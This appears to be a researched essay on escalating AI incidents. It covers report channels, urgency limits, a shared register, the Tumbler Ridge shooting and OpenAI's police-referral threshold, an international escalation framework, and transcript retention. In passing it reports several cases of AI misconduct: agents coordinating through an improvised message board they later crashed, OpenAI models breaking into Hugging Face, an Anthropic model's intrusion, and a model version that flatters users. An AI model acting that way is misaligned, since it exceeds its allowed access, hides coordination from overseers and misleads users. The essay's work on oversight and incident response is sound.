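| Automated monitoring | The engineer on call, or a trained reviewer for flagged content | Measure, value, threshold, segment, start time | Logs, model version and a sample of outputs | Is it real, and should the feature stay on? One hour | Staff treat wrong content as a technical glitch |
| Internal testing and staff | A named person who can stop a launch, plus an anonymous route | What the person saw, in which version, in how many attempts | Test transcripts and the version tested | Hold the release or go ahead? Before the release | The doubt goes to the manager whose launch it would delay |
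| Users and outsiders | A support worker with a direct line to the system's team | The exact answer, time, product version, and who suffered harm | The conversation and the settings at the time | Is anyone in danger, and could others be affected? Same day | Support pays a refund and closes the case |
| Media | The press office together with an engineer | Exact prompts and answers, account type, time of publication | Transcripts, standing instructions, filter settings, written rules | Is it still happening? One hour | Staff treat it as a question of wording |
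| Regulator | A lawyer together with an engineer | Date of arrival, behaviour in question, date due | Everything the letter covers | Who stops the deletion of records? Same day | Lawyers draft an answer while the fault continues |

The one-hour deadline for alerts matches Microsoft's practice. Its teams try to reduce the harm within the first hour by blocking inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours they look for the same pattern in thousands of related items, and they fix the cause later. Meghnagi and colleagues add that an engineer should be able to cut an AI agent's access to one outside service within minutes, without taking the whole application down. The on-call engineer needs advance permission to do this at 2 am without waking a director.

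Engineers can destroy evidence while trying to restore a service. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, gives an example from the months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. By May 2026, a team had noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, but had not understood why this mattered. The agents later used the board so heavily that they crashed the service hosting it, and OpenAI wiped the notes when it rebuilt the service. Copying the service's data before the rebuild would have preserved them.

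A company should send testers' doubts to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. It can also record each doubt and whether it turned out to concern a real fault. After a year or two it would know what share of doubts were justified, which OpenAI's managers had to guess in April 2025.

Before closing a complaint, support workers also need to check whether an AI system gave the answer and whether it could have given the same answer to someone else. If both are true, the case goes to the system's team even if the customer is already happy. Researchers' reports can still go to the security team, as long as someone there passes bad answers on to the people who run the model.

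### Four limits on urgency

How fast to act depends less on the channel than on what will happen if nobody does anything. Four events can make waiting costly:

- further harm: the failure hurts more people than the organisation is willing to accept
- loss of evidence: the system deletes the records, or a repair overwrites them
- a legal deadline: the time for a report or an answer runs out
- publication: a journalist or a user makes the failure public

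For each report, the organisation estimates when each event will happen and acts before the earliest:

time to act = min(harm, evidence, law, publication)

This rule is also a synthesis. We can test it on five invented reports to a retailer that uses a chatbot, offers its customers credit and deletes transcripts after 30 days.

| Report | Further harm | Loss of evidence | Legal deadline | Publication | Act within |
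|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert: the chatbot can't reach the refund rules and is answering without them | 1 hour | 30 days | None | None known | 1 hour |
| Complaint: a customer objects to an answer from 27 days ago | 1 week | 3 days | None | None known | 3 days |
| Tester's doubt: the version due in two days flatters people | 2 days | 30 days | None | None known | 2 days |
| Press question: the chatbot gives teenagers dangerous dieting advice | 1 hour | 30 days | None | 7 hours | 1 hour |
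| Regulator's letter: why did the software refuse certain people credit? | Unknown | Tonight | 30 days | None known | Tonight |

The one-hour limit on the alert assumes that the chatbot gives 40 wrong answers an hour and that the retailer has decided to tolerate no more than 40.

The reporter's deadline is seven hours away, but teenagers are getting the advice now. A press office that considers only the publication time could spend the afternoon on its statement while the advice continues. The regulator allows 30 days for a reply, but the system deletes the oldest day of transcripts each night. If the lawyers leave the deletion running until they reply, every transcript the company held when the letter arrived will be gone.

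Acting here means removing the earliest time limit, which is often much quicker than finishing the investigation. Saving the customer's transcript takes a few minutes, and the complaint can then wait up to a week. Switching the chatbot to fixed answers about refunds stops it from giving wrong ones, and the engineers can look for the cause in the morning.

The rule has gaps. If a tester has a doubt about a model with no release date, all four limits are empty and nobody has to reply. A default deadline, such as an answer within five working days, would fix this. Staff also often don't know how much harm a new report involves, as with the regulator's letter. They then have to assume something fairly bad until they have checked, which is reasonable when the check takes an hour.

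The rule also ignores how likely a report is to be true. If 99 in 100 of a classifier's flags are wrong, a company can't switch off its chatbot for each one. The first action should therefore depend on the false alarm rate. A person should take a quick look at a flag, and the company should shut the system down when an engineer has reproduced a failure. Microsoft advises staff to raise concerns early because an unnecessary escalation does little harm and a late one can do a great deal. That is good advice inside a company, but less clearly right for reports that go outside, since someone else has to deal with the false ones, as the clearing house that received Amazon's million mistaken reports did.

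### One register for all reports

Separate intake paths can scatter the evidence. The engineer has the alert, support has the complaint, and the press office has the journalist's email, so each sees only a minor problem. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four owners for any AI incident (the security team, the team that runs the AI platform, the application owner, and the legal or privacy office) and warn that nobody responds unless their roles are clear.

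Keeping the intake paths separate and having each one make an entry in a shared register works better than a single queue, which would bring the evidence together but delay urgent reports. The entry needs only the time, channel, system, segment, behaviour, earliest known occurrence, severity level, person in charge, and what prompted the report. Staff must be able to write "unknown" in any field, or they will put off making the entry until they have looked everything up.

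The register should link to a log of recent changes that lists every new model version, instruction, filter, source document and routing rule, with the time it took effect and the segments it reached. Such a log might have helped Anthropic connect the complaints to its August 2025 load-balancing change sooner, though a large company may make hundreds of changes a day, so the relevant one could still be hard to find.

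Staff should link reports of the same incident but keep each as a separate entry. If they merge the reports, the organisation can no longer tell a regulator how it first learned of the incident or use the overlap between channels to estimate how many incidents it missed.

Confidential reports can be entered too, without the reporter's name or the details. An entry such as "hiring software, graduate applicants, older people rejected, staff" is enough for a match. In a small team, even that could reveal who made the report, so whoever handles the anonymous channel may have to describe the segment more loosely.

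### One fault that arrives by four channels

In an invented example, an energy supplier's chatbot tells households with prepaid meters how to get emergency credit when their money runs out. At 2 pm on Monday the supplier replaces the help pages that the chatbot reads. By mistake, its Android app gets the pages for business customers, who can't have emergency credit, so the chatbot there starts telling households they can't have it either.

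| When | Channel | Report | What the team would do on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 am | Monitoring | Android chats have been 30% shorter since Monday afternoon | File a low-priority ticket, since short chats can mean good service |
| Wednesday, 4 pm | Customer | The chatbot in the Android app refused credit on Tuesday evening, and the house had no heating overnight | Grant the credit and close the case |
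| Thursday, 11 am | Staff | A call-centre worker has had two callers with Android phones quote a rule on emergency credit that she doesn't know | Tell her that the rule doesn't exist |
| Friday, 10 am | Media | A local reporter asks why the supplier has stopped emergency credit | Reply, correctly, that the policy has not changed |

The register shows the connection on Thursday. The complaint and the worker's report agree on the system, the segment and the behaviour. How suspicious is that? Suppose the register gets 60 reports a week about 12 systems, each with five segments and ten kinds of behaviour, which makes 600 combinations. If reports fell on these at random, the expected number of matching pairs each week would be

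(60 × 59 ÷ 2) ÷ 600 ≈ 3

and the expected number of matching threes would be

(60 × 59 × 58 ÷ 6) ÷ 600² ≈ 0.1

Two matching reports justify a quick look. Three would occur by chance about once in ten weeks, so they justify an immediate investigation. Real reports cluster on the busiest systems, so chance matches will be more common than this estimate suggests.

The quick look on Thursday also turns up Tuesday's alert, which lists the same system and segment, with the behaviour marked "unknown". According to the alert, the trouble began on Monday afternoon. The change log lists three changes that week.

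| Change | Took effect | Segment | Could it be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New help pages | Monday, 2 pm | Android app | Yes |
| New model version | Monday, 1 pm | Website | No, since the reports concern the app |
| Stricter content filter | Wednesday, 6 pm | All | No, since the refusals began earlier |

An engineer saves the new pages, asks the chatbot the same question using the old and new versions, and restores the old pages by Thursday lunchtime. Staff then search the stored transcripts for every Android user who has asked about emergency credit since Monday afternoon and offer them the credit. When the reporter writes on Friday, the press office can explain what went wrong, how long it lasted, and how many households it affected.

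Without the register, the press office would have given a true answer about the policy, and the chatbot would have gone on refusing people. I made the clues in this example match, but real staff may describe the same behaviour differently, one writing "payments" and another "credit", so they need one short, shared list of behaviours.

### Tumbler Ridge: detection without escalation

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. Two were members of her family, and the others were five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier over violent content and had not told the police, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's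 ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported later that month.

OpenAI confirmed this in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which the company required for a referral.

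The Wall Street Journal had reported that Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence over several days, and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities before management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary. In a lawsuit filed in September, British Columbia alleges that the reviewers had concluded she posed a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. OpenAI's letter mentions no such recommendation, and no court has yet decided the matter.

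On either account, detection and triage worked. The monitor flagged the conversations, people read them, and the case reached managers who could have called the police. The process failed at the last step, because the rule for passing a case outside the company required more than the conversations contained. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, because someone planning violence may not tell a chatbot the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account.

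The ban may have made the case look closed. A ban can stop someone from using the product for harm, but it does nothing about a danger outside the product, and it removes the company's best view of that danger. Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, although it had a system meant to catch people who return after a ban. A reviewer who closes a case should therefore have to record whether the action ended the danger or only cut off the company's view of it.

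An escalation rule also needs to specify whom to contact. Seek Your Sounds reports that, according to the province, OpenAI met provincial officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and a day later asked them for a contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. In its letter, OpenAI promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police.

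Sam Altman apologised to the town in April, in a letter that Fortune (2026) quotes. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. The province claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. That is possible but hard to prove, because nobody knows what the police would have done with a report of violent conversations in June 2025, or whether it would still have mattered eight months later.

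### The case for not calling the police

According to Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI set a high threshold because people can find it distressing when police turn up at their door over something they typed. Many users agreed. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when the company disclosed that its reviewers might pass on threats against others. OpenAI said at the time that it did not report users who talked of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy. In *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, heise online asked which country's police would get the reports, since the company might not know where a user lived.

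TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* collects further objections from lawyers and researchers. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford says that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns over many sessions. Chinmayi Sharma of Fordham University warns that biased tools could flag minority groups more often. She also rejects the comparison with therapists, who in some places must warn potential victims, because therapists are trained and can lose their licences. People may also stop telling a chatbot about their troubles if they fear a police visit.

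These objections are serious because real attacks are rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that reviewers read 10,000 conversations a classifier has flagged for violence, and five of the users really are planning an attack. If the reviewers refer 80% of the planners and 2% of everyone else, the police get four real cases and about 200 false ones. A company that refers them all is in effect judging that missing an attack is more than 50 times as bad as sending police to an innocent person. Most people would probably accept that where a school is the target. But the calculation leaves out users who stop confiding in the chatbot and police visits that turn violent.

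British Columbia argues that privacy did not prevent OpenAI from reporting the user. The company already had the user's name, email address and approximate location, and its privacy policy allowed it to share data with the authorities to protect the public. This is a fair reply to the claim that OpenAI could not contact the authorities, but a weaker one to the claim that it should rarely do so.

There are also steps between a ban and a police report. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's current process. Trained staff assess each flag in context, including the user's behaviour over time. They send the more serious cases to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. The wording of that threshold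 has not changed, but the target, means and timing no longer have to be explicit.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals that quarter but gave no baseline. Outsiders can't tell whether the new threshold is too high or too low without knowing the number of referrals in earlier quarters, the number of flagged cases, and what the police found.

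When an organisation loosens or tightens its threshold, it is also sensible to review old cases. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. The register makes such a review easy because staff can list every case they closed under the old threshold.

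Regulators also became involved when British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February about its policies and its chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The commissioner's office says the company did not comply, so the office opened an investigation in June and ordered the company to produce the information in September. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

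### Rules built for single events

Tumbler Ridge involved one person and a few days of conversation. Escalation rules have more trouble with harm that builds up from many small events, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found when they tried out a set of rules on ten incidents. Their framework, published in April, is meant to settle when an AI incident needs an international response. It asks eight questions in order:

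1. Did AI help to cause the event?
2. Does the event fall outside the rules' scope, as military uses might?
3. Is it so dangerous that it needs escalation before anyone is hurt, such as the theft of a model's weights?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and how severe was it on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it take more than one country?
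7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The result is "escalate", "alert" (share information) or "discard" (no international response). Of the ten incidents, five were rated "escalate", two "alert" and three "discard". The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear chain of causes, such as a state-backed hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

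Two incidents passed only because of the fourth question. They were Grok's production of sexualised images, which peaked at about 6,700 an hour, and psychological harm to chatbot users. Each image or conversation fell below the threshold on its own, and only the total crossed it. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together. The European Union's rules for banks and other financial firms require them to combine related computer failures that have the same root cause.

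Gomez and colleagues' own severity scale did less well. They report that grouping the cases led to escalation on severity, which requires level 4. But they also report that neither incident reached level 4 in any category of harm under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine these scores. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the escalation seems to have rested partly on the assessors' judgement.

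An organisation can make the same mistake internally. Suppose a billing assistant overcharges 500 customers a day by £5. Each complaint gets the lowest severity level and a refund, and none reaches the £10,000 loss that triggers escalation. If the register totals linked reports and includes an estimate of the customers who did not complain, the recorded loss reaches £10,000 on the fourth day.

Some harms have no particular start or end date. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions" and give the psychological harm to chatbot users as an example. A rule to escalate whenever such harm exists would always be triggered, and people would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and escalate only when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set the level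 or increase that requires action.

Monitoring only for a rise in harm misses harm that was there from the start. A chatbot that has always harmed a few thousand people a week will never set off an alarm if that number stays steady. Gomez and colleagues worry that developers left to themselves would each choose their own baseline. Someone outside the team being measured should therefore decide how much harm is tolerable, and how large a rise.

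The framework was tested on only ten incidents, and different assessors might have answered some of the questions differently. An incident that closely matches Tumbler Ridge was classed as "discard" because AI was a possible means of detection and did not cause the shooting. "Discard" means only that no international response was necessary. The classification also depends on disputed facts, since British Columbia alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the shooter's violent ideas. An organisation using similar rules for its own triage would also need to ask whether it knew of a danger to someone, whatever the cause.

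### How long to keep the evidence

Every path in the table depends on records, and privacy rules push organisations to keep fewer of them. Microsoft notes that AI systems often come with minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs, which makes it harder for investigators to establish what a user saw. It advises organisations to decide how to balance privacy and record-keeping before an incident, rather than under pressure.

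A simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose half of all reports arrive within 30 days of the failure, half of the remainder in the next 30 days, and so on. If a company keeps transcripts for R days, the share of reports that arrive after the transcript has gone is 0.5 raised to the power R ÷ 30. For a chatbot with a million conversations a day, that gives:

| Transcripts kept for | Reports that arrive too late | Conversations in storage |
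|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 30 million |
| 90 days | 12.5% | 90 million |
| 180 days | 1.6% | 180 million |
| 365 days | 0.02% | 365 million |

Each extra month of retention adds as many private conversations to the store as the month before, but prevents only half as many reports from arriving too late. On these figures, extending retention from 30 days to 90 looks worthwhile for most organisations, but extending it from 180 to 365 does not. However, very long delays are more common in practice than in the model. Anthropic took about seven months to find the earliest intrusion by one of its models, and eight months passed between Van Rootselaar's ban and the shooting.

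An organisation does not have to treat all its records alike. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend logging prompts, outputs, the tools a system used, the documents it looked up and the identity of the user, then guarding the logs as a sensitive archive with strict access controls, a time limit and masking where possible. One workable scheme would keep:

- the full text of all conversations for 30 to 90 days
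- the full text of any conversation that a user reported or a reviewer judged serious, until the case is closed and any legal duty to keep it has ended
- a random 1% of conversations for a year, with names and contact details removed
- the time, model version, segment and classifier scores of every conversation for a year or more, without the text

At a million conversations a day, the 1% sample comes to 3.65 million a year. Staff could use it to trace when a common fault began, but it would almost never contain the conversation behind a late complaint. The company would depend on the customer's copy for that, so the app should make it easy to save or attach a conversation. The records without text could still confirm that the conversation took place, which version was used, and whether a classifier had flagged it.

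Masking has limits, because people describe their jobs, illnesses and families in ways that identify them without a name. A court can also order a company to hand over whatever it keeps. On 3 December 2026 a US judge ruled that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT should become public, apart from narrow redactions such as advice on making weapons. OpenAI had argued for secrecy, partly on privacy grounds, but the judge found that it had not given specific and compelling reasons, as CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports. Few users will be at the centre of such a case, but anyone whose conversation is in the archive bears some of the risk. That is a reason to put the time limits on storage in writing and to delete on schedule anything not needed for an open case.
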